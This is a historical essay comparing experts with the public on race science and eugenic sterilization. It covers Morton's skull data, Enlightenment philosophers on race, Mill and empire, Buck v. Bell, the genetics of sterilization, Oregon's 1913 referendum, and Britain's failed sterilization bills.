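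The best direct evidence is a set of handwritten seed measurements that historians had thought lost. Mitchell (2018) found them in Morton's own copy of his 1840 catalogue and reported them in *The fault in his seeds*. For skulls that Morton measured with both seed and shot, the switch to shot added an average of 1.9 cubic inches for Africans and 3.4 for Caucasians. This is the reverse of Gould's pattern, and the difference is not statistically significant. Only five of the skulls were African, so the measurements can't clear Morton completely, but they don't support the charge against him.

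Gould also made mistakes. When he recalculated the Native American average for 1839, he left out 34 of 144 skulls. Six of those should have stayed in by his own rule, and Lewis and colleagues found that all six were small. He also accused Morton of never reporting averages for groups with large skulls, such as the Iroquois, when Morton had reported them. Both errors favoured Gould's belief in racial equality.

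### What the skulls could not show

Even perfect measurements would not have supported polygenism or slavery. Friedrich Tiedemann, professor of anatomy at Heidelberg, reached the opposite conclusion from very similar data three years before *Crania Americana*. For *On the Brain of the Negro, Compared with That of the European* (1836), which he read to the Royal Society in London, he filled 248 skulls with millet seed and weighed the seed. He never calculated an average for each race, but Mitchell has done so.

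| Race, in the terms of the time | Morton 1839, average (cubic inches) | Tiedemann 1836, average (ounces) | Tiedemann 1836, smallest to largest (ounces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 87 | 39.6 | 27.8 to 57.5 |
| Mongolian | 83 | 38.4 | 25.0 to 49.2 |
| Malay | 81 | 38.6 | 19.4 to 49.2 |
| American | 80 | 39.2 | 31.8 to 59.0 |
| Ethiopian | 78 | 37.2 | 25.0 to 54.3 |

Morton inferred a racial ranking from average skull sizes. Tiedemann focused on the ranges, which overlapped almost completely. In his data the average Caucasian and African skulls differ by about 2.4 ounces, while the largest and smallest Caucasian skulls differ by almost 30. He concluded that anatomy gave no reason to place Africans below Europeans "in a moral or intellectual point of view", and ended by praising Britain for abolishing the slave trade.

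Tiedemann's conclusion has held up much better than Morton's, but his reasoning was not much stronger. He believed that brain size and intellect were closely connected, and he readily reported how much lighter women's brains were on average, so by his own premises he should have calculated the racial averages too. His other evidence was better. He observed that writers who called Africans stupid had mostly seen them enslaved on sugar plantations, and he listed Black people who had distinguished themselves when they had the chance, including Anton Wilhelm Amo, who earned a doctorate in philosophy at Wittenberg.

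Morton's argument has several gaps. He measured whatever skulls people sent him, which Kaplan and colleagues consider useless as a sample of any population, and his races were not meaningful biological groups. He took no account of sex or height, although bigger people tend to have bigger heads. Climate also matters. Asher (2024), in *Could 19th-Century Authors Have Noticed Bergmann's “Rule” in Humans?*, found that skull capacity in both men's data rises with latitude north of the equator, as one would expect if bodies tend to be larger in cold places, but neither man noticed this pattern.

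Two further steps in the argument are worse. A difference in average skull size doesn't show that two groups have no common ancestors, and even a real difference in intellect would not entitle one group to own another. Thomas Jefferson, whose low opinion of Black people's reasoning Tiedemann quoted and rejected, conceded the second point in an 1809 letter, though he owned slaves until he died. He wrote to Henri Grégoire, a French bishop who had published a book on Black writers, that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made Newton lord of other people.

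Frederick Douglass put the same objection to an academic audience in July 1854, at the commencement of Western Reserve College in Ohio. He was the first Black speaker to give the main commencement address at a major American college. The president, faculty and trustees tried to get the students to withdraw the invitation, but nearly 3,000 people came. Douglass complained that the ethnologists compared the most cultivated white men with Black people who had had no education, when very few white men would meet that standard either. He also accused Morton of going out of his way to separate the ancient Egyptians from other Africans. He thought the evidence favoured common descent, but argued that Black people would have the same human rights even if it did not.

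Douglass relied on the Bible as well as on evidence, and he dismissed any theory connecting humans with monkeys as "scientific moonshine" five years before Darwin published such a theory. But he was right about human unity, the unfair comparison and rights, and the Harvard professor was wrong. Douglass found it strange that "a phalanx of learned men" were trying to divide humanity in the name of science, and he took this as proof that a nation's moral growth can lag behind its knowledge.

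### Hume, Beattie and Kant on race

Tiedemann also named David Hume as someone he was refuting. In 1753 Hume added a footnote to his essay "Of National Characters", saying that he suspected Black people, and all other non-white peoples, of being naturally inferior to whites. He claimed that no other race had ever produced a civilized nation or an eminent individual. He had heard of a learned Black man in Jamaica, almost certainly the poet Francis Williams, but guessed that people admired him the way they might admire a parrot that speaks a few words plainly.

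James Beattie, professor of moral philosophy at Marischal College in Aberdeen, answered Hume's footnote in his *Essay on the Nature and Immutability of Truth* (1770). He pointed out that the inhabitants of Britain and France had been just as uncivilized two thousand years earlier, so a people's present condition proves nothing about what it can become. He added that Mexico and Peru had built empires without European help. He also argued that Hume could not know about every individual in Africa, and that it was absurd to expect distinction from a slave who could not read and could do only what his master ordered. These arguments were all available to Hume when he revised the footnote for the edition that appeared in 1777, after his death. He dropped the claim about other peoples but kept the one about Black people.

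Immanuel Kant used the footnote in 1764 to support his low opinion of Africans, and in the same book he treated a man's black skin as proof that what the man said was stupid. In essays on race from 1775 to 1788, he held that all humans came from one stock, which had carried the seeds of several races, and that climate had then developed these permanently. Kant also believed in a racial hierarchy, though this theory does not imply one. In the 1788 essay he repeated a report that freed slaves would not do any real work.

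In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), however, Kant condemned European conquest overseas and described slavery in the Caribbean sugar islands as extremely cruel. The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld argued in 2007 that he had changed his mind about the racial hierarchy by then, since he no longer used it in his published arguments and gave all peoples the same legal standing. Robert Bernasconi and others disagree. Kant never retracted his earlier claims, and a person can oppose slavery and conquest while still thinking some races inferior. In 1802 he also let a former student publish his geography lectures, which rank whites highest, although much of that text came from notes that were decades old. Kleingeld's reading explains more of what Kant wrote in the 1790s, but scholars still disagree about whether he changed his mind.

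Johann Gottfried Herder, a Lutheran clergyman who had studied under Kant, reached a better view sooner. In his *Ideas for a Philosophy of the History of Mankind*, which he began publishing in 1784, he argued that humanity does not divide into four or five races, because the differences between peoples are gradual. Lewis and colleagues describe modern findings on human variation in similar terms. Herder had access to much the same travel books as Kant, who reviewed the work and was not persuaded.

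### Philosophers for and against empire

Denis Diderot made perhaps the clearest case against European colonies in passages he wrote anonymously for the Abbé Raynal's *History of the Two Indies*, a bestseller of the 1770s and 1780s. He argued that anyone may settle an empty land, and that if only part of it is empty, newcomers may work that part. If people already live throughout the land, he argued, a visitor may ask only for hospitality, and the inhabitants have every right to resist if he takes more.

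In a 1793 pamphlet, Jeremy Bentham told the French to give up their colonies. He asked what right they had to govern people who had not chosen them and how anyone could govern well from so far away, and he argued that colonies cost more than they brought in. But when he finally put the pamphlet on sale in Britain in 1830, he added a note exempting British India.

John Stuart Mill joined the East India Company, which governed much of India, at seventeen and spent thirty-five years drafting instructions to its officials. In *On Liberty* (1859), published the year after he left, he argued that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He did not apply this principle to children or to whole societies that he considered backward. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", he wrote, provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves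 it.

William Smith had defended slavery with much the same argument three years earlier. Mill hated slavery, and he thought it was lazy to explain differences between peoples by inborn nature. He also required despotic rulers to produce results, but he didn't say who would judge whether they had. In practice, the Company and Parliament did. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill admitted that a nation governing another is tempted to manage it for its own profit. He proposed leaving India to expert administrators like those he had worked with.

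When Parliament reviewed the East India Company's charter in the early 1850s, Indian associations in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras sent petitions complaining about the Company's government and asking for a share in it. The petitioners were mostly prosperous and educated, and they did not ask for independence. But they were still better placed than Mill, who never visited India, to say whether the Company's despotism was improving them.

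### The Governor Eyre controversy

In October 1865 a crowd of Black Jamaicans attacked the courthouse at Morant Bay and killed about twenty people. The governor, Edward Eyre, declared martial law. Over the following weeks his forces killed 439 people, flogged about 600 and burned 1,000 houses. Eyre also had George William Gordon, a mixed-race politician who had criticized him, taken from Kingston, where martial law did not apply, to Morant Bay, where a military court hanged him. A royal commission found the punishments excessive, and the government dismissed Eyre.

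Mill thought dismissal was not enough. He led the Jamaica Committee, which tried to prosecute Eyre for murder, and Charles Darwin, Thomas Huxley and Herbert Spencer supported it. Thomas Carlyle organized Eyre's defence, joined by John Ruskin, Charles Dickens, Alfred Tennyson and the physicist John Tyndall, a close friend of Huxley. Historians also disagreed. Goldwin Smith, who had just given up the chair of modern history at Oxford, campaigned against Eyre, while Charles Kingsley, who held the Cambridge chair, spoke at a banquet in Eyre's honour.

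Mill accepted that Britain could rule people without their consent, but he insisted that its officials were subject to the law when they did so, which makes it hard to describe him simply as an apologist for empire. He was more demanding about officials' legal accountability than the grand juries, which refused to indict two of Eyre's officers in 1867 and Eyre himself in 1868. But grand jurors were men of property, and a working-class crowd in London had burned Eyre in effigy. The controversy divided both the public and the elite, and nobody counted how many people took each side.

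### What voters decided about equal suffrage

Galie's *The 1821 Constitutional Convention and the Constitutionalizing of Racial Discrimination* describes how a New York convention abolished the property requirement for white voters in 1821 but added one for Black voters. A Black man had to own property worth $250 to vote. In 1845 the state's voters abolished property qualifications for holding public office by 114,900 votes to 3,901, according to figures from the Historical Society of the New York Courts (2019). A year later only 85,306 voted to abolish the property requirement for Black voters, and well over 200,000 voted to keep it. Since voters had so recently dropped the requirement for officeholders, concern about property is unlikely to explain the second result.

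Voters refused again in 1860, when a little over a third supported repeal. Abraham Lincoln won New York that day with about 362,000 votes, but fewer than 200,000 people voted for equal suffrage, so at least 160,000 of Lincoln's supporters did not vote for it. In 1869 repeal lost more narrowly, with about 47%, and the 15th Amendment overrode the result the following year. *The Quest for Black Voting Rights in New York State* counts nine northern states and territories that held referendums on Black suffrage, seven of which rejected it. Iowa accepted it, as did Minnesota on the third attempt, and both had very few Black residents.

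Some white voters supported equal suffrage. New York History Blog reports that in 1846 repeal of the property rule won 73% of the vote in Clinton County and 71% in Essex County, both in the far north of New York, though only ten counties voted for it. The rule kept most Black men from voting on repeal, and no women could vote. Black New Yorkers had held a state convention in Albany in 1840 to campaign for equal suffrage, so they would almost certainly have voted for repeal.

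### Comparing the elite with the public

Agassiz, an eminent scientist, can be compared directly with the public on suffrage. In 1863 a member of a federal commission on the freed slaves asked him for advice. Agassiz supported emancipation and equality before the law, but he opposed social equality and warned against quickly giving Black people all the privileges of whites. Most of New York's voters would have agreed with him. His science did not make him a better judge of suffrage than they were, and it gave him another reason to reach the wrong conclusion.

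Ordinary churchgoers probably judged the question of common ancestry better than Agassiz did. No one polled them, but they had learned that everyone descends from Adam, and polygenists complained constantly about the clergy. Their belief was correct but not based on the evidence, and it did not stop many of them from defending slavery or voting against equal suffrage.

The philosophers are harder to compare with the public, because no electorate voted on Hume's footnote or Mill's exception for barbarians. But Beattie and Herder avoided the mistakes of Hume and Kant in the same period and with the same information, so those mistakes can't be explained just by saying that everyone thought that way at the time. A layperson in 1780 who wanted to defer to an expert on race would have had to choose among them, and reputation would have been a bad guide. Kant ranked Hume far above Beattie and mocked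 Beattie in print for misunderstanding Hume, and most philosophers since have also considered Hume the more talented of the two. Similarly, almost any educated American looking for an authority on human origins in 1854 would have chosen Agassiz over Douglass.

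## American scientists, courts and voters on eugenic sterilization

Charles Davenport, the zoologist who did most to make eugenics respectable in the United States, trained at Harvard, where Agassiz had taught. In 1910 he opened the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, with money from Mary Harriman, the widow of a railroad magnate. Its fieldworkers visited the families of asylum inmates and drew up pedigrees, often judging dead or absent relatives by what other people remembered of them. Davenport used the pedigrees to argue that single genes caused complicated traits. Allen's *Eugenics and Modern Biology* lists alcoholism, pauperism and "feeblemindedness" among the traits that eugenicists considered genetic. Doctors used the last term for people they thought had a mild intellectual disability, and in practice for many who were merely poor or had had a child outside marriage.

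### How eugenics became respectable

Eugenicists found a ready audience among Americans worried about immigration, which rose from 225,000 people in 1898 to 1.3 million in 1907, according to American Heritage's *Race Cleansing in America*. Their eminent supporters included Alexander Graham Bell, the Johns Hopkins pathologist William Welch and the Yale economist Irving Fisher, all listed as supervisors of the Eugenics Record Office in a medical journal's editorial, *To the Rescue* (1915). The editorial said of Mary Harriman's gift to the office that "no humanitarian endeavor has ever equalled this work of love".

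By a widely repeated count, 44 colleges offered courses on eugenics in 1914 and 376 did by 1928. *Genetics and Eugenics* (1916), a textbook by the Harvard zoologist William Castle, went through three printings in eight months. Frank Taussig, another Harvard professor, wrote in a popular economics textbook that "certain types of criminals and paupers breed only their kind" and that society had a duty to stop them (Harvard Magazine, 2016). Support extended beyond white academics. LibreTexts' *Eugenics in the United States* counts W. E. B. Du Bois and professors at Howard and Tuskegee among those who favoured some form of eugenics.

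Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907. Woodrow Wilson, a political scientist who had just stepped down as president of Princeton, signed New Jersey's law as governor in 1911. The law covered "feeble-minded, epileptics, rapists, certain criminals, and other defectives", according to *Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities*. But courts in New Jersey, New York, Michigan and Indiana struck down their states' laws between 1913 and 1921, usually because the laws singled out people in institutions or gave them no proper hearing.

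Harry Laughlin, the superintendent of Davenport's office, therefore drafted a model law that he hoped would survive in court. *Kallmann Syndrome* reports that his list of people to sterilize included alcoholics, the poor, and people who were blind, deaf or deformed. Virginia adopted a narrower version in 1924 and looked for a case to test it.

### Buck v. Bell

The state chose Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old in the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded. Her foster parents had sent her there after she became pregnant. She later said their nephew had raped her. Laughlin testified in writing that she was feebleminded by heredity, although he had never met her. A social worker said Buck's seven-month-old daughter had a look that was "not quite normal". Buck's lawyer, a former director of the Colony and a friend of the opposing lawyer, called no witnesses.

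In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilization law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that because the nation may ask its best citizens to give their lives in war, it may also ask a lesser sacrifice of those who "sap the strength of the State". He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes, and that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". Louis Brandeis, the Court's leading liberal, joined him. Pierce Butler, a Catholic, dissented without giving reasons.

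Buck had done ordinary work at school until her foster parents took her out. Her daughter made the honour roll before dying of an infection at eight. Even on the eugenicists' own theory, the family did not have "three generations of imbeciles". The justices could not have known about the daughter's schooling, but they accepted a hereditary diagnosis based on the family's reputation and a brief look at the daughter as a baby.

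Time's 1936 article *Sterilization Flayed* counted 27 states with sterilization laws. More than 30 states had such a law at some point. Most estimates of the number of people sterilized exceed 60,000, about a third of them in California, and *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* puts the total at almost 70,000. Until the end of 1927, slightly more than half of the people sterilized were men. According to Cohen, women made up 67% of the institutionalized people sterilized over the next five years, and institutions admitted many of them just for the operation. The Supreme Court has never overturned *Buck v. Bell*.

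### What the genetics implied

Davenport believed that feeblemindedness came from one recessive gene, so a person would have the condition only if they inherited a defective copy from each parent. If he had been right, the effect of sterilization would follow from a principle that the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy (1908) set out in a letter to *Science*.

Let *q* be the share of the gene's copies that are defective. If people choose their partners without regard to the gene, a fraction *q*² of the population has two defective copies and is affected. A further 2*q*(1 − *q*) are carriers, who have one defective copy and are healthy but can pass the defective copy on. If the state sterilizes every affected person before they have children, only carriers and people with no defective copy become parents. Half the carriers' copies are defective, so the share in the next generation is *q*(1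 − *q*) divided by (1 − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q*/(1 + *q*). After *n* generations it is *q*/(1 + *nq*).

For a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000, *q* is 0.01. After 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, it is 0.01/(1 + 1), or 0.005. The square of that is 0.000025, so the condition still affects 1 person in 40,000.

| Generations of complete sterilization | Rare condition | Common condition |
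|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,201 | 1 in 121 |
| 10 | 1 in 12,100 | 1 in 400 |
| 100 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 12,100 |

Progress is slow because nearly all the defective copies are in healthy people. In the rare case, there are 198 carriers for every affected person, and about 98% of affected children have two unaffected parents. *Defective data* quotes a similar observation from a 1930 report by the superintendent of a Lancashire asylum: among 2,500 inmates of one institution, "very few parents are certifiable defectives".

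Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist who favoured eugenics, applied this reasoning to feeblemindedness in 1917. He took an American estimate that 3 people in 1,000 were feebleminded, which meant that more than a tenth of the population carried the gene. If everyone affected were sterilized or segregated, the rate would take more than 8,000 years to fall to 1 in 100,000.

Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, replied in 1924. He objected that Punnett had looked thousands of years ahead when what mattered was the next few generations, and that feebleminded people often married one another, which would bring more of the defective genes within the state's reach. Both objections are sound in principle, although Leonard (2019), in *The Elimination of Mental Defect (Eugenics Reviews, 1924-25)*, calls Fisher's statistics "very dodgy". The right-hand column of the table shows a fall of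 about 17% in the first generation, and Hardy had warned that his result assumed random mating.

Fisher's reply supports sterilization only if the condition is common, has a simple genetic cause, and the state finds nearly everyone who has it. American programmes reached far too few people. If 1% of the population was feebleminded, there were more than a million such people in the 1930s, but American doctors sterilized perhaps 70,000 people in all the years these laws were in force.

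The eugenicists were also wrong that a single gene caused feeblemindedness. As early as 1913, David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London said that Davenport's office used "fallacious methods of reasoning", according to Cain's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*. Heron's laboratory was itself a centre of eugenics, and its staff feared that bad American work would discredit the cause. A 1928 newspaper article, *Mental Deficiency*, reported that Thomas Hunt Morgan, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on genes, thought it extravagant to claim a single gene for feeblemindedness. Intellectual disability has many causes, including infections, birth injuries, poor nutrition and a large number of different genes. Because Punnett's figures assume a single gene, they show that sterilization would have failed even if the eugenicists' theory had been true, rather than what it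 would really have done.

### If the genetics had been right

Refuting the eugenicists' genetics doesn't settle whether forced sterilization would be wrong if the genetics were right. Some conditions are inherited as simply as Davenport thought feeblemindedness was. Huntington's disease, which destroys the brain in middle age, comes from a single dominant gene, so each child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting it. If the state could identify everyone with the gene in childhood and sterilize them all, the disease would almost disappear in one generation. Hardly anyone now thinks this would justify forced sterilization.

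People who agreed about the science disagreed at the time about whether eugenic sterilization was right. The anonymous editorial *Vasectomy and Eugenics* (1911) supported compulsory sterilization of "idiots and feeble-minded persons" on the ground that "there are no inalienable rights, not even that of life itself". *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913), published in another medical journal, accepted that insanity and feeblemindedness were hereditary but objected that sterilization would take away "the natural right to reproduce one's kind". It compared the policy to Sparta's practice of leaving deformed babies to die.

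The best-known argument that the state may override such a right is Holmes's comparison of sterilization to compulsory vaccination and the military draft, and neither comparison works well. When the Court upheld compulsory vaccination in 1905, the man who had refused it faced a five-dollar fine. Vaccination also protects the person who receives it and leaves him able to do everything he could do before. A draft is supposed to select soldiers by a general rule in an emergency, whereas sterilization laws applied to people the state had already locked up, most of them poor. Holmes's reasoning would also let the government take a healthy person's kidney, since that is a smaller sacrifice than the deaths it can demand of soldiers.

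Some supporters of sterilization may have been wrong only about the facts. They may have believed that the operation would prevent a great deal of suffering, and would have opposed it on the same principles if they had been better informed. This can be tested by looking at what supporters did when the information improved. Punnett still thought a world without feeblemindedness desirable, and he hoped that geneticists would find a way to detect the carriers. This was logical, but Lionel Penrose (1946), a leading British authority on intellectual disability, later estimated that about two people in three carry at least one serious recessive defect. Genetics had not been the whole reason for other advocates, who stopped relying on heredity and argued that feebleminded people made bad parents. North Carolina carried out most of its sterilizations after 1945, long after geneticists had given up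 Davenport's theory.

### The objectors

The scientists who criticized eugenics mostly disputed its factual claims. Franz Boas, a professor of anthropology at Columbia who had measured thousands of immigrants and their children, argued in 1916 that eugenicists ignored the effects of environment, and he called eugenics "a dangerous sword". But he also wrote that the proper field of eugenics was preventing people with proven hereditary defects from having children.

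Herbert Spencer Jennings, a geneticist at Johns Hopkins, showed in the 1920s that Laughlin had misused statistics to make southern and eastern European immigrants look defective. He also explained to general readers why sterilization would reduce feeblemindedness only slowly. Yet he thought enlightened people should support measures to stop the feebleminded from having children, because every case prevented was a gain.

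The most authoritative attack on the sterilization laws came in 1936 from a committee of the American Neurological Association led by Abraham Myerson, a Boston neurologist and psychiatrist. Its members were experts on the conditions the laws covered. They found no scientific basis for sterilizing people for crime or bad character, and too little knowledge of heredity to justify most of the existing laws. They recommended that doctors sterilize only patients with certain diseases, including Huntington's, and only with the consent of the patient or a guardian. These recommendations were a moral improvement as well as a scientific one, though consent means little if an inmate must give it to be released.

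Catholic authorities rejected compulsory sterilization on principle. Moral theologians had argued about it in the 1910s, and Pope Pius XI settled the matter for Catholics in 1930 with the encyclical *Casti Connubii*. He wrote that "public magistrates have no direct power over the bodies of their subjects" and that they may never damage the body of someone who has committed no crime, for eugenic or any other reasons. This left room for sterilizing criminals as punishment. His argument did not depend on any claim about heredity, so no discovery could have refuted it. Catholic campaigners helped defeat sterilization bills in several states, including Louisiana.

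None of these theologians was an authority on genetics, but they had trained in moral reasoning, so they were closer to ethicists than Boas, Jennings or Myerson were. They were right about compulsory sterilization of the innocent earlier than most scientists, and for a better reason. This is only weak evidence for moral expertise, because in the same encyclical the pope condemned all contraception, even by married couples, and most people today, including most Catholics, think he was wrong about that.

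Fairbanks, Kiladi and Radick (2026) describe early geneticists as "far from unanimous". Some were keen supporters, some were open opponents, and others stayed out of the debate. Until about 1930, supporters were easier to find than opponents.

### Oregon's voters and the 1937 poll

Oregon held a referendum on its sterilization law in 1913. Bethenia Owens-Adair, a physician and campaigner for women's suffrage, had lobbied the legislature for such a law since 1905. The legislature passed a bill in 1909, but the governor vetoed it because, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Oregon State Board of Eugenics*, it did too little to protect people of sound mind. Another bill became law in February 1913. Seven men and two women then formed the Anti-Sterilization League and collected enough signatures to force the referendum. That November, voters rejected the law by 53,319 to 41,767, or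 56% to 44%, as Freeman recounts in *Oregon Anti-Sterilization League*.

Voters did not reject everything on the ballot. *Multnomah Votes for Bridge Bonds* (1913), a Portland newspaper's report the next morning, noted that every other state measure under challenge had won a large majority in Multnomah County, including money for the university and compensation for injured workers. Women also voted, having won the right a year earlier.

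It is harder to say what Oregon voters were rejecting in 1913. The ballot title, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure Nos. 304-305, Sterilization of Criminals Referendum (1913)*, mentioned "habitual criminals, moral degenerates and sexual perverts" in state institutions, but not the feebleminded. The League argued that the law was too broad and that nobody had shown sterilization to be necessary or effective. According to the University of Vermont, its members pointed to Australia, which had begun as a prison colony and turned out well. This was a good argument against the idea that criminality is hereditary, and it required no knowledge of genetics. But a voter could accept all the League's arguments and still support a narrower law with better safeguards.

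The 1913 vote on sterilization in Oregon did not purely divide ordinary people from the elite, since the opponents included a judge, a doctor and a priest. Their most vocal campaigner, Lora Little, was an alternative healer who distrusted orthodox medicine in general. In 1916 she put a ban on compulsory vaccination on the Oregon ballot, and it failed by only 374 votes out of almost 200,000, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Anti Compulsory Vaccination, Measure 6 (1916)*. Holmes later used compulsory vaccination to justify sterilization, whereas Little rejected both. Some of the votes against sterilization probably came from suspicion of doctors, which happened to lead voters to the right answer in 1913.

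The legislature passed a new law in 1917, this time with a review board. With Little busy opposing vaccination, the League could not organize a second referendum. A court struck the law down in 1921, but the legislature passed another in 1923 that lasted until 1983.

The other main evidence of public opinion is a poll that *Fortune* magazine published in 1937. About two thirds of respondents approved of compulsory sterilization for "mental defectives", 63% approved of it for habitual criminals, and 15% opposed both. The magazine's pollster, Elmo Roper, interviewed a small sample chosen to resemble the whole population (Cushman, 2002, *Mr. Dooley and Mr. Gallup*). Such quota samples were less accurate than modern ones because interviewers could choose whom to approach within each group, but an error large enough to reverse these majorities is unlikely.

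The 1913 Oregon vote and the 1937 *Fortune* survey don't show that Americans changed their minds in between. Oregon was one small state, and its voters were judging a particular law that gave officials wide powers, whereas *Fortune* asked about a general policy. Respondents in 1937 had also had a generation of instruction in eugenics. The Eugenics Archive's *Eugenics Popularization* describes a 1926 exhibition in Philadelphia that used flashing lights to warn that "some Americans are born to be a burden on the rest", and reports that psychologists such as Edward Thorndike taught eugenics to future schoolteachers. Many respondents may therefore have been repeating what professors had told them.

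But by the time of the poll, some of the best-informed experts had moved away from eugenic sterilization. The neurologists' report had come out the year before. In 1935 reviewers for the Carnegie Institution, which by then funded the Eugenics Record Office, had judged the office's records worthless for studying human heredity, and the office closed at the end of 1939. Although Oregon's voters had been ahead of Davenport and most of their own legislators in 1913, the public in 1937 lagged behind Myerson's committee. The policy the public supported, though, was largely one it had learned from earlier experts.

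People in asylums and prisons had almost no part in either the referendum or the poll. Time's article gives some idea of what they might have said, reporting that half a dozen Oklahoma convicts had recently escaped from prison to avoid the operation.

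## Why Britain never passed a sterilization law

Eugenics began in Britain, where the scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. By 1930, prominent British doctors, biologists and writers wanted the law to allow sterilization on eugenic grounds. Parliament never agreed, even though most British campaigners asked only for voluntary sterilization. It is hard to say whether the public deserves the credit, because it never voted on the question.

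### Detention first

Parliament did pass one law that eugenicists wanted. The Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 gave local authorities the power to detain "mental defectives", a legal category that included the people Americans called feebleminded. *Developing Eugenic Consciousness* (Barad, 2016) gives the vote as 230 to 38.

The Act's most stubborn opponent was Josiah Wedgwood, a Liberal MP from the pottery family, who kept the Commons up late with one amendment after another. He objected that the Act would let officials and specialists lock up people who had committed no crime, and he accused eugenicists of wanting to breed working people like cattle. He had no special knowledge of mental deficiency, and his objection did not depend on what caused the condition. He later joined the Labour Party, whose MPs would make similar complaints about sterilization.

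In 1929 a government inquiry, the Wood Committee, reported that the rate of mental deficiency had almost doubled in twenty years, to more than 8 people in 1,000. Part of the increase came from better counting, but the report alarmed people, and the Eugenics Society, the main British campaigning body, had a bill ready. As Tredgold describes it in *The Eugenics Society's Draft Sterilization Bill*, the bill would have let a local authority sterilize a person it was sending to an institution or placing under guardianship, if the Minister of Health and the Board of Control, which supervised such institutions, agreed. A parent also had to consent, except in some cases, but Tredgold's summary includes no requirement to ask the patient.

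### What the doctors objected to

The Society had trouble persuading doctors. In July 1930 its president, Bernard Mallet, asked the statistician Ronald Fisher for a pamphlet containing "something technical and rather difficult to understand", preferably with a formula or two, to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they assumed. Fisher never wrote it, but, as *Defective data* recounts, the Society was already distributing thousands of copies of his 1924 reply to Punnett, in which he predicted a fall of about 17% in the first generation.

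Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist with long experience of such patients, called this figure an "absurdity". He chaired the medical committee of the Central Association for Mental Welfare, a largely voluntary body that looked after people with mental deficiency outside institutions. He had found that only about one in twenty certified patients had a certified parent, so even sterilizing every patient could reduce the next generation's numbers by only about 5%. The Society's secretary, the psychiatrist C. P. Blacker, then learned that Fisher had meant his figure only as an academic exercise based on Punnett's assumptions, and the Society removed it from the next edition of its pamphlet.

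Tredgold made his full case in *A Note on the Sterilization of Mental Defectives* (January 1930). He rejected the claims that general sterilization would prevent much deficiency, save money or make patients happier. He argued that patients discharged after the operation would still need supervision. Without it, he thought, they would drift into destitution and crime, and would spread venereal disease because they no longer feared pregnancy. He preferred to keep most of them in institutions. But he thought sterilization might suit some stable, well-behaved patients who could find work outside, and he discussed making it a condition of their discharge.

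His medical committee took the same position that September. According to the Central Association for Mental Welfare's *Sterilization of Mental Defectives*, the doctors knew of no evidence that wholesale sterilization would greatly reduce mental deficiency. They supported legalizing sterilization in selected cases with adequate safeguards, and wanted an official inquiry before any bill.

Tredgold and Fisher therefore disagreed sharply about how much sterilization would achieve but much less about whether it was permissible. Tredgold explicitly set aside religious and ethical objections as outside his province. He was right about the 17% figure, which shows that he knew his patients' families better than a statistician did, but it is little evidence of how good his moral judgment was. His alternative was to confine many people, perhaps for life, which Wedgwood had considered the original injustice.

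### The 1931 bill

On 21 July 1931 Archibald Church, a Labour MP, asked the Commons for leave to introduce the Society's bill. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, his motion would have let mental defectives undergo sterilization "upon their own application, or that of their spouses or parents or guardians". *Defective data* describes the bill as requiring the consent of both the patient and the family, as well as the Board of Control's approval, but the motion would have allowed a relative to apply instead of the patient. Church admitted that the proposal might be "in advance of public opinion". He also told the House that it was a first step towards compulsory sterilization, which gave people more reason to doubt that sterilization would stay voluntary.

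Hyacinth Morgan, a doctor and Labour MP, opposed the bill as an attack on the working class and accused eugenicists of intellectual snobbery. Other opponents doubted that people classed as mentally deficient could give informed consent. The House voted 167 to 89 against allowing the bill to be introduced, and 130 of the 167 were Labour members.

Many educated people outside Parliament supported the bill. The Evening Post (1931) named the novelist H. G. Wells and Ernest Barnes, the Bishop of Birmingham, among them. The Spectator's *The Sterilization Bill*, an editorial published after the vote, rejected much of the eugenicists' science. It cited a survey of 3,500 defective children in which only 7% had a parent with any sign of mental defect, and it concluded that sterilization could address only a small part of the problem. But the magazine still regretted the bill's defeat and said the case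 for compulsory sterilization would be "overwhelming" if it could stamp out mental deficiency. It quoted Holmes's opinion in *Buck v. Bell* in support.

### What the Brock Committee found

In June 1932 the Minister of Health appointed a committee under Laurence Brock, the chairman of the Board of Control. Several large organizations had asked for an inquiry, but the historian John Macnicol found that Blacker privately admitted the Society had organized the demand. Brock belonged to the Society, as did committee members Fisher and Tredgold. Brock also met Blacker in secret to help him improve the Society's draft bill.

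After 36 meetings and 60 witnesses, the committee reported in January 1934. It could not say how mental deficiency was inherited. Its witnesses disagreed, and it admitted that nobody could predict with certainty whether a particular couple would have an affected child. It still concluded that the main cause was "some inherited peculiarity", and estimated that only 9% to 20% of cases had purely environmental causes, such as injury or syphilis.

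The committee had also asked local authorities about the children of mentally defective parents. From the replies, it estimated that nearly a third of those who survived infancy would be defective and more than two fifths abnormal to some degree. MPs later quoted these figures as startling. The figures do not separate heredity from the effects of growing up poor with a parent who could not cope, and they are consistent with Tredgold's finding that few defective people had defective parents.

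Suppose that 800 children in a population of 100,000 are mentally defective, roughly the rate reported in 1929, and that 5% of them, or 40, have a defective parent. If a third of the children of such parents are defective, these parents have 120 children. Sterilizing all the parents before they had children would have prevented 40 of the 800 cases, along with the births of 80 children who were not defective. Lawrence Greensmith, a university student with normal hearing whose parents were both deaf, was in a similar position to those 80. In 1929 he wrote to the *Sunday Times* to object to an article that recommended sterilizing deaf people.

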